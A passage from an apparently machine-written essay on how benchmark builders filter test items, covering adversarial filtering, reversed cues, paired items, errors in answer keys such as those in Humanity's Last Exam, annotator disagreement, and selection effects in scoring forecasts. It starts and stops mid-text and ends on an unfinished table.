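5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or when the set has shrunk to its target size.

The classifiers are deliberately weak. If such a simple method can predict an item's answer from other items' answers, Le Bras and colleagues suspect that a pattern in the dataset is responsible. Using these classifiers spares the designer from having to think of particular cues to look for, like the word "nobody".

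Applying this method to SNLI, with RoBERTa as the adversary, cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. A random cut to the same size lowered it only to 88.3%, so most of the fall came from which items were left. When RoBERTa was given only the hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the one third expected from guessing.

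But the representations are computed from both sentences, so a linear classifier may get an item right because of a shortcut or because RoBERTa has already compared the sentences correctly and encoded the answer. AFLite can't distinguish these cases, so it removes easy items along with flawed ones. A hypothesis-only filter is narrower because its model never receives the premise and so can't compare the two sentences.

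### Deleting a cue can reverse it

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-option items, and the longer option is correct on 700 of them. A model that always picks the longer option scores 70%. To remove this shortcut, the designer deletes the 700 items where the longer option is correct. The longer option is wrong on all 300 remaining items, so a model that always picks it now scores 0%, but a model that always picks the shorter option scores 100%.

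The designer should have kept all 300 of those items and a random 300 of the other 700. The longer option would then be correct on exactly half of the 600 items, so length would be useless as a cue. The table also includes two models that can each answer 40% of the items from knowledge, both where the longer option is correct and where it isn't.

| Model | All 1,000 items | The 300 left after deletion | 600 balanced items |
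| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the longer option | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the shorter option | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise picks the longer | 82% | 40% | 70% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise tosses a coin | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last two models have the same knowledge, but only the balanced items give them the same score. The model that uses length scores too high on the full test and too low on the filtered test, where it falls below chance.

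The effect is weaker with more options. If a cue always points to a wrong answer on four-option items, a guesser who avoids that answer still has three to choose from, so their score rises only from 25% to 33%.

AFLite can avoid the reversal if it removes items slowly. Suppose its classifiers can use only length, and it removes at most k = 100 items per round. In the first round, the classifiers learn to pick the longer option. The 700 items where that option is correct then have a predictability score of 1 and the other 300 a score of 0, so AFLite removes 100 of the 700. After four rounds, 300 of each kind remain, the classifiers can no longer beat chance, and the filtering stops. With k at 700, a single round would leave only the 300 reversed items.

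Video-Index shows signs of a reversed cue. To build it, Song and colleagues removed every item that one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could answer from the text, the options or a single frame. They also removed items that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, could answer from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in order. This last step may also have removed items that the model answered by understanding the video rather than by using a shortcut. From the remaining items, they chose the 840 hardest whose answers they could verify.

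On these items, nine small open models scored between 1.4% and 7.5% without the video. Random guessing would score 10% on ten-option items and more on items with fewer options. The nine models probably tend to pick the same wrong answers as the model that did the screening. With the video, the small models scored only 9.4% to 19.0%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% on the same frames.

GPT-5.1's result on the filtered version of MicroVQA may have a similar cause. Even with the images, it answered 37 of the 240 remaining questions correctly (15.4%), when guessing would get about 48. If the text suggests a wrong answer on most of these questions and the model often follows the text, it will do worse than guessing. But the shortfall is a little under two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

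Some test designers include misleading options on purpose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a set of questions called S-MME, each with a wrong option that looks right to someone who has seen only the text or a short clip. These questions work well for detecting reliance on shortcuts, but the scores are a poor estimate of how much a model knows, because a model that picks the misleading option scores lower than one that guesses.

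### Checking what is left

A designer can look for a reversed cue by training a new text-only model on the remaining items. In the 300-item set above, such a model would quickly learn to pick the shorter option.

Brown and colleagues recommend another check: remove the same number of items at random and compare the results. They used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with the most predictable answers, then tested a video model they had trained on similar questions. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7. When they removed 54% at random instead, the gap stayed at 12.4 on average, which shows that the choice of questions mattered.

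An automatic method based on AFLite widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where Brown and colleagues had found few learnable patterns, their pruning did no better than random removal.

The hand-written rules also changed what the test covers. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can also create new patterns in the answers. For example, over half of the counting questions in the original VSI-Bench have the answer "2", and if a designer removed too many of those, a model could guess better by avoiding "2". Brown and colleagues didn't retrain their text-only model on the pruned set to check for new patterns.

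### Balancing instead of deleting

When the cue is the position or letter of the answer, a designer can balance it without removing any items. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses four versions of MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark from an earlier section. Each version rearranges the options so that a different letter is never correct, and a model's score is its worst result on the four. GPT-2, an old model that nearly always answers A, scored 23% on the original MMLU and 0.7% on the version without correct As. This worst-case score penalises a preference for one letter, whereas an equal number of correct As, Bs, Cs and Ds would only stop the preference from helping.

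Balanced pairs also work for cues that nobody has identified. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues built the second version of VQA, a dataset of questions about images, by matching each question with two similar images that have different answers. For example, "Is the umbrella open?" might come with one photo of an open umbrella and one of a closed umbrella. A model that uses only the question will give the same answer both times, whatever cues it finds in the wording, so it can't get both right.

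TwinPast applies this to video. Yang and colleagues made 350 pairs of videos. The two videos in each pair have the same ending and the same question, with the same options in the same order. Only the earlier events differ, and they change the correct answer. For instance, one question is which of two objects went into a box first. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos.

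| Test-taker | Single answers correct | Both answers in a pair correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, last four frames | 42.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 frames from the whole video | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Best system that watches the video as it arrives | 71.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, complete video | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| People who could replay the video | 93.4% | 88.3% |

The first row shows why pairs are useful. The last four frames are identical in both videos, so Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer for both and never got a whole pair right. It still got 42% of individual answers right, which would look respectable on a multiple-choice test.

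A model that answers at random gets about 17.8% of pairs right. Yang and colleagues therefore take the share of pairs a model gets right and subtract the share where it swaps the answers, giving each video the other's correct answer. If a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the videos, the expected difference is zero. DeepSeek-Flash, using only the last four frames, got 3.1% of pairs right and swapped the answers on 3.7%.

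Pairs don't protect against shortcuts in the part that differs. For example, the two histories might have different lighting, and the lighting might correlate with the answer. Yang and colleagues checked for this by covering the part of the picture that contains the deciding evidence. On 175 pairs, the paired score of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash fell from 82.9% to 12.0%. Covering an equal area elsewhere only lowered it to 81.7%, so the model mostly relied on the right evidence.

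The main drawback is that someone has to find or make the second version of every item. That is feasible for photos and short videos but impossible for an event like last year's election, which had only one winner.

### What happened with 18 different adversaries

An adversary also affects how models compare with each other. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of this, using 18 language models of the BERT generation. They used each model in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on the resulting questions. They did this for two language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and for two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

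A modified version of AFLite learned only from training items and then filtered a separate set of test items. It had no limit on how many test items it could remove in one round, and the first round usually removed more than half.

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa. On both language inference datasets, all the models scored about 35% to 45% after filtering with the strongest adversaries, while guessing gets about 33%. Scores on the other two datasets fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

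On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple cues, and that a weak adversary leaves the items on which those cues fail. This is the same problem as in the example with 700 and 300 items. Setting no limit on how many items are removed in the first round would make the problem worse.

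The models' ranking changed from one adversary to the next. Strong models still tended to rank above weak ones on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but strong adversaries changed the order much more on the language inference datasets.

Models also did especially badly on tests they had helped create. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so the copies must have shared weaknesses from before that training.

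Le Bras and colleagues' results on SNLI show the same bias. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 percentage points on the full dataset, by 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary, and by 5.6 when RoBERTa was. A filter built with one of the competitors can therefore change the size of a lead by several points, even when it doesn't change the winner.

The filter also tended to keep items that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI, and at least three had to agree for the item to be included. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in the first round, whichever model was the adversary. Agreement on the items it kept was lower when the adversary was stronger. Some of these items may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy counts only the majority's answer as correct.

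Phang and colleagues also looked at two datasets whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In ANLI, a language inference dataset, the target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the 18 models were at chance on the first round. Nearly all were at chance on the later rounds, except for the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large was clearly below chance. AdversarialQA, a reading test, was harder than the ordinary version for every model, and more so when the target was stronger. Phang and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions about such datasets because there are so few of them.

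### Is the unstable ranking the filter's fault?

Phang and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, arguing that adversarial filtering worked as intended because stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly all models, not only for the adversary. If most of the remaining items are too hard for every model, the models will mostly guess, and the ranking will be partly random. Phang and colleagues also think items with low agreement could be valuable if the scoring took the disagreement into account.

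Random noise could explain some of the changes in ranking. Eighteen models spread over ten percentage points are about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remain, the standard error of a score near 40% is about 1.5 points, so neighbouring models could easily swap places. The original ranking was also uncertain at the top, where the best seven models on MNLI were within 1.7 points of each other. But noise would move a model up as often as down, so it can't explain why models did worse whenever a related model was the adversary.

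Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score. They also suggest combining several adversaries, which might make the filter fairer to each. This would take more computation, however, and would still favour items with low agreement.

Newer studies suggest that a text-only filter carries over from one model to another. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos about data, screened out 75.5% of 28,897 candidate questions. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered samples of the removed and remaining questions without the videos. All five scored higher on the removed questions, by 22.9 to 32.2 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, got 60.0% of the removed questions right and 36.5% of the others. So the filter found questions that are generally easier to answer without the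 video, but this comparison doesn't show whether the filter affects all models equally when they can see it.

The evidence on rankings is weaker. Asadi and colleagues report that filtering changed the order of their three models on two of three benchmarks, and they think shortcuts had distorted the original order. But both changes were between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After filtering, Gemini led by only about 5 of 428 questions on one benchmark, and GPT-5.1 led by only about 10 of 514 on the other.

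Song and colleagues cite Phang's result as a reason to leave Qwen3-VL-8B, their main screening model, out of the statistics on how well Video-Index agrees with other rankings. A model can also influence a test by checking the answer key. Claude Opus 5 verified the answers to the hardest candidate questions, so questions on which it misread the video may have been more likely to be dropped, which would raise its score. Even with any such advantage, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% when given tools for inspecting the videos, below GPT-6 Astra's 79.3% with the same kind of tools.

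## Mislabelled, ambiguous and unpredictable items

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the recorded answer is wrong. Adversarial filtering keeps both kinds, so it can remove most of the correctly labelled items from a test while leaving almost all the mislabelled ones.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them. The designer removes every item that a strong model passes. The model passes 90% of the correctly labelled items, so 97 of the 970 remain. It passes a mislabelled item only when it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which happens on 3 of the 30, so 27 remain. Of the 124 items left, 27 (22%) are mislabelled. A perfect model would score 97% on the original test but 78% on the filtered one.

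The problem gets worse as the filter gets stricter, because only the number of sound items shrinks.

| Sound items the filter keeps | Sound items left | Mislabelled items left | Share mislabelled | Perfect model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no filter) | 970 | 30 | 3% | 97% |
| 50% | 485 | 27 | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% | 78% |
| 2% | 19 | 27 | 58% | 42% |

Studying only a strong model's mistakes can have the same effect as filtering the test. A model that scores 95% on the original test has failed 50 items, and up to 30 of those failures could be due to errors in the answer key.

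Errors in the answer key can also make a worse model score higher than a better one, if the worse model learned from some of the same faulty sources as the people who wrote the key.

| Items | Passed by A | Passed by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 873 sound items that the filter removes | 860 | 840 |
| 3 mislabelled items that the filter removes | 3 | 3 |
| 97 sound items that it keeps | 78 | 68 |
| 27 mislabelled items that it keeps | 1 | 14 |
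| Score on all 1,000 | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| Score on the 124 left | 63.7% | 66.1% |

The wrong answer keys give B 13 extra passes on both the full and the filtered test. On the full test, A more than makes up for them, partly because it passes 20 more of the easier items than B does. The filter removes that lead. If both models had passed every item the filter removed, filtering would not have changed their order.

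### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to fail a question that had no answer options, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

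The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If the contributor's answer was wrong in 3% of the attempts, and the models were marked wrong on 90% of those, that would be 1,890 bad questions, or about 15% of the 13,000. This is a rough estimate, since one question could account for several attempts. Repeated attempts may also raise the share of bad questions, because a contributor who keeps editing a question until every model fails may stop at an edit that accidentally introduces a flaw.

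Expert reviewers then narrowed down the questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to check every solution in full because so many questions were highly specialised. After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors and had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions. Their final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A sample of 200 gives that figure a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

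Outside estimates are similar or higher. Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse argued in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organisers had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the figure at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The recorded answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them, and some others were too vague to have a single answer.

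The gap between 18% and 25% matters when cleaning a test. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that was essential to confirming the answer. Deleting every question with one objection would therefore lose some good questions, probably the ones that require the rarest knowledge. However, the organisers consulted the original authors when settling disputes, and authors tend to defend their answers.

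### What happened when researchers corrected the key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. Experts checked each question, answer and worked solution, with help from language models that attempted every question eight times. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

More than 27% of HLE was usable, because many repairs affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, and others fixed notation. The scores give a better idea of how many repairs mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole text-only exam and 29.9 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items made up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

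The table shows the five models that agree. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after | Unchanged items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
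| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Correcting HLE's answer key didn't change the order of the models on the whole exam, but it narrowed GPT-5.2's gap to Gemini from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed items, which make up a quarter of the exam, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

The corrected items were also easier. Grok got 43% of them right, against about 24% of the unchanged ones. You'd expect this if many of the corrected items had passed the original screening only because their keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the people making the repairs could consult answers from several models, which may have pulled some of the new keys towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

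Cleaning can also skew a test's mix of subjects. Zhai and colleagues repaired items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle most questions. They couldn't determine whether the recorded answer was right for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the engineering and humanities items that failed the first check. They argue that leaving out a valid item mostly narrows a test's coverage, while including a flawed one biases the results. I think this understates the harm of leaving items out. If the missing items come mainly from a few subjects, models that are good at those subjects will score too low. Zhai and colleagues avoid the worst of this by publishing the uncertain items as a separate set.

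The HLE organisers accept that the original exam has a "noise ceiling". If 15.4% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. The organisers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Artificial Analysis already lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses one called HLE-Diamond in its current index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

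### Cheaper ways to find a wrong key

Few benchmark builders can afford to have experts solve every item, but they can start with the items that models fail. If wrong keys are concentrated there, as in the calculation at the start of this section, checking those items will find most of the wrong keys.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes this on a small scale, with 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers checked the original exam papers for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The other questions they checked were fine as exam questions, but some were hard and others depended on an image or an earlier question that the models couldn't see. Deleting every question that the models failed would have removed the hard ones too.

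*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, by Vendrow and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to samples from fifteen popular benchmarks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. They inspected the questions on which leading models disagreed with the answer key, then corrected or removed the faulty ones. Models still failed some elementary problems on the cleaned versions. This result is informative only because they cleaned the benchmarks first, since the last few failures on an easy benchmark are the ones most likely to come from errors in the answer key.

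Checking only the items a model fails misses any wrong key that matches the model's answer. In the example with 1,000 items, this check would find the 27 wrongly keyed items that the strong model fails but miss the 3 on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Those 3 items would continue to count a wrong answer as correct. Checking a random sample of the passed items would give the designer some idea of how common such cases are.

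Catching errors before the test exists is better still. The organisers of a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a mathematics question only if at most three of five models answered it correctly. They also required a written solution, not to score the models but to make contributors think their answers through, and in several cases writing it exposed a mistake. Contributors could read and challenge each other's questions, and a question that every model failed went back to its author for another check. This threshold is less strict than HLE's, since a question can stay in when three models solve it, and their agreement with the author is some evidence that the key is right.

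### When people disagree about the answer

Rechecking doesn't help if there is no single right answer. In the first section's example, nine judges split five to four on whether a sarcastic comment was rude. A tenth judge could turn the majority into a tie without anyone having made a mistake.

Language inference has many items like this. Told that a man is holding a guitar on a stage, one reader will say this implies he is a musician, and another will say he could be a stagehand. In 2020, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 inference items for a dataset called ChaosNLI. The items they chose from SNLI and MNLI were ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed with the recorded answer.

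The models of that time were almost perfect on items where the 100 people largely agreed, and barely better than guessing where they didn't. The items with low agreement accounted for most of the models' common errors. This helps explain why Phang and colleagues found lower agreement on the items that their stronger adversaries kept. These models are obsolete, but even a better model can't reliably predict the recorded answer if it depends on which five people happened to be asked.

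Suppose 60% of people would choose "implies" for an item and 40% would choose "neither". A panel of five will have a majority for "neither" 32% of the time. With 100 people, that chance falls to about 2%. More annotators therefore give a more reliable majority, but 40% of people still disagree with it.

A fairer score than accuracy compares the model's probabilities with the whole distribution of judgements. If a share q of people choose an answer and the model gives it probability p, the expected squared error against a randomly chosen person is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is the formula from the first section, with people's choices in place of events. For q = 60%, a model that assigns 100% has an expected error of 0.40 and one that assigns 60% has an expected error of 0.24, although both would get full marks for accuracy.

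Scoring against the distribution of people's answers only makes sense if they disagree about meaning or taste. Half of the pharmacy students in the earlier example don't know that grapefruit juice affects simvastatin, and a model shouldn't score higher for reproducing their errors. The HLE reviewer who knew about an old paper was in the minority. So before using the distribution, a designer needs to find out why people disagree, for example by letting them discuss the item. If they agree once they've seen the evidence, the item needs a better key. If they understand each other and still disagree, the designer should score against the distribution or ask a clearer question.

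Deleting disputed items is simpler, and it's reasonable if they are just badly written. But judging borderline comments is most of a moderator's job, so a test of whether a model can moderate comments needs to include them.

### When nobody could know the answer

A forecasting question with irreducible uncertainty is still valid, but the scoring should account for that uncertainty. This means asking for probabilities, grading them with a proper scoring rule, and including enough questions for luck to average out.

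Errors in the answer key don't average out as a test gets longer. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 80% to one side of every question. Her squared error is 0.04 when that side occurs and 0.64 when it doesn't, so her expected Brier score is 0.16. Chance alone gives her average score a standard error of 0.024 over 100 independent questions and 0.0024 over 10,000. If the organisers record the wrong outcome on 3% of questions, her expected score rises to 0.171, however many questions there are. The extra 0.011 is less than half the standard error with 100 questions, but more than four times the standard error with 10,000.

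Wrong keys affect scores in much the same way as irreducible uncertainty. On the filtered test with 124 items, a model that answers every item correctly matches the key only 78% of the time. If it reports 100% confidence, it looks overconfident even though its answers are all right, and its expected squared error is 0.22. Reporting 78% confidence would lower that error to 0.17.

HLE has probably had this effect. Its organisers report that most models were badly overconfident on the exam, based on calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer key, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the whole exam and from 63 to 28 on the changed items. So some of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the key, though a lot remained after the correction.

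### Filters that are supposed to keep the good items

Some filters try to avoid these problems by being more careful about what they remove. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, propose a method that takes out three kinds of item:

a) easy items, which seven open models all answer correctly with more than 80% confidence (a random tenth of these stay in)

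b) items that the models probably saw in training, which they all answer correctly with the same confidence when they see only the answer options

c) near-duplicates, which the method finds by comparing representations of the items, like those in AFLite. It deletes a random half of each cluster.

This cut ARC, a set of school science questions, from 3,530 items to 1,097. MMLU shrank from 14,042 to 8,000 and CommonsenseQA from 1,221 to 802. The best model's score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, but the rankings of eleven models hardly changed.

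The stable rankings are less reassuring than they seem, because six of the eleven models were also among the seven used to decide which items were easy. Removing an item that all six pass takes one point from each of them, so it can't change their order. Better evidence is that the filtered rankings agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

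The method has no human check, and it keeps questions with wrong answer keys unless all seven models confidently give the same wrong answer. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Removing the easy items, which made up 35% of the benchmark, would raise that share to 10% if none of them were faulty. The effect is much milder than in HLE's case because the method removes an item only if it is easy for every model.

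Of the items the filter might wrongly discard, near-duplicates worry me most. "Is 91 divisible by 7?" and "Is 92 divisible by 7?" are almost identical, but a model that gets both right has shown more than a model that gets only one right. The balanced pairs in the previous section depend on this similarity, and a filter that randomly deletes half of a cluster would break up many of them. Step b can also give the wrong result, since a model that has never seen a question may still pick the right answer because the other options are silly.

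### Using people as the check

Another approach is to keep an item that models fail only if people can answer it. In 2024, Sung and colleagues proposed AdvScore, which gives a dataset a high score when people do well on it and models don't. It estimates both groups' abilities with item response theory and marks down items that seem poor, such as those that skilled people disagree on. They applied it to 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models to track whether adversarial datasets remained hard for models released between 2020 and 2024.

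This protects well against an ordinary wrong key, because people will fail the item too. It doesn't work if the key records a popular misconception. Most people might then match the key while the models give the true answer, and the item would look ideal.

AdvScore's standard also rules out any question that the available people can't answer. Most HLE questions would fail it if ordinary volunteers were answering, and many would fail even with professors, unless each professor saw only questions from their own speciality. The method suits tests of everyday abilities much better than tests of what the strongest models can do.

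*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a current test built on a similar principle. It has 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each group of four related prompts grew out of one that was easy to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to fail. Mistakes in the answer key should be easy to spot, because anyone can check the answers.

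The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. SMART filtering would probably have removed most of these prompts as too easy, along with the evidence that the models are unreliable. Errors in the answer key also matter more under the stricter score, because one wrong answer in the key can make a model fail a whole group of four prompts. With 136 groups, each group with a wrong key would lower the highest possible score by 0.7 points.

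### Dropping items that weak models pass more often

A designer can also delete items that weak models pass more often than strong ones, as Balkır and colleagues did before their adaptive tests. This pattern, called negative discrimination, often indicates a wrong answer key, but the rule also deletes some correctly keyed items and keeps some wrongly keyed ones.

When few models are tested, deleting items that more weak models than strong ones pass can remove good items by chance. Suppose strong models each have a 60% chance of passing a sound item and weak models each have a 50% chance. With five models of each kind, more weak models than strong ones will pass the item 26% of the time. With fifty of each, this still happens about 13% of the time.

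The rule also misses the wrong answer keys that adversarial filtering is most likely to leave behind. If the recorded answer is so odd that no model ever gives it, weak and strong models fail the item equally often, so the rule does not flag it.

Sometimes strong models really do worse. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Applying the rule would have removed many of the questions that revealed this.

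## Selecting on outcomes or on the failures of tested models

Some filters select items based on the results, such as keeping only the questions with a surprising outcome or only the items that a particular model got wrong. The remaining items look hard partly because of luck. A good forecaster can miss a surprising outcome through bad luck, and a model can get an item wrong through a slip it wouldn't repeat.

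Filtering forecasting questions is safe if the filter uses only information that was available before the forecast. A proper scoring rule then stays proper, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. If the filter uses what happened afterwards, the scoring rule becomes improper.

To see why, suppose the researcher keeps a share k₁ of the questions on which the event happened and a share k₀ of those on which it didn't. Among events with a true probability of q, the share of kept questions that resolve "yes" is

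k₁q / (k₁q + k₀(1 − q))

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score on the kept questions by reporting this number instead of q. The two are equal if k₁ = k₀, meaning that the outcome doesn't affect which questions are kept. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version of the formula that also covers numerical forecasts.

A filter that seems harmless can still break the rule. In a set where 10% of questions resolve "yes", a designer might balance the answers by keeping every "yes" and one "no" in nine. Events with a 10% chance then happen half the time among the kept questions. On those questions, a forecaster who honestly says 10% gets a worse Brier score (0.41) than one who says 50% (0.25).

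Balancing doesn't cause this problem for experts answering exam questions, where q is 0 or 1. The formula then gives back q, so someone who knows the answer has no reason to change it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict a catastrophe every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted a tornado for every region every day would have had a perfect record on Finley's tornado days.

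They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and random noise, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster doesn't know the predictable part and always says 0, the long-run average.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
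| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's overall, yet it is the smallest of the three on the largest outcomes.

Those outcomes are all above 1.64 and average about 2.06. Noise usually helped make them that high. Only a third of that average, about 0.69, was predictable, so the perfect forecast is about 1.38 too low on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.19, which is only about 1.13 too high.

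This reversal requires a lot of noise. With the same bias and cutoff, the extremist has the smaller squared error only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. Lerch and colleagues likewise find that the perfect forecaster wins even on extreme outcomes when the predictable part is large enough. Many questions about politics and the economy are probably on the noisy side.

They also tried this on real forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, using the same counterpart of the Brier score for numerical forecasts that Siegert used for temperatures. For growth one quarter ahead, a model with parameters that change over time scored 0.292 over all quarters, better than the 0.330 of a simpler model with fixed parameters. On the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model scored better, with 0.654 against 0.659 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.870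 against 0.970 for forecasts four quarters ahead.

A tenth of the data is only about eleven quarters, so the new ranking could be chance. But the inflation results look absurd, because all four models in the study seemed to predict inflation in the highest-inflation quarters better four quarters ahead than one.

Lerch and colleagues also cite a 2010 paper by Denrell and Fang on economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The economists who were most accurate on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

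The same thing happens if a researcher keeps only "surprising" questions, which the crowd got wrong. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives 80% to one answer on each of 100 questions, and a contrarian always gives that answer 20%. The crowd's favored answer will be wrong on about 20 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score on all 100 questions | Brier score on the 20 surprises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 0.16 | 0.64 |
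| Contrarian | 0.52 | 0.04 |

To find out who can see surprises coming, it is better to take every question on which a forecaster strongly disagreed with the crowd and count how often she was right. This keeps the contrarian's 80 false alarms, which the filter removes. The *TimeSeek* study used this method on Claude's large disagreements with the market. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping questions by forecast is not a problem, because forecasts of 20% should come true 20% of the time, whichever questions they were given for.

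### Filters that only look safe

A filter based on crowd forecasts can still depend on the outcome if the crowd forecasts were made later than the model's. Suppose a model makes its forecasts on day 1, and a researcher keeps the questions whose market price is near 50% on day 30. By then, the price reflects a month of news that the model couldn't have known.

Take events that have an 80% chance on day 1. In 60% of cases, good news arrives and the price rises to 100%. In the other 40%, it falls to 50%. The 80% forecast was right, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the filter keeps only the cases where the price fell to 50%, and half of those events happen. On them, the 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

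Forecasters may also be able to influence which items count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two systems for forecasting hourly rainfall. The agency wants to know whether System B forecasts heavy rain (at least 20 mm) better than System A. System B's developers see A's forecast before they issue their own, and B will be shut down if it doesn't beat A.

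| The agency scores only the hours when | How a developer can exploit this |
| --- | --- |
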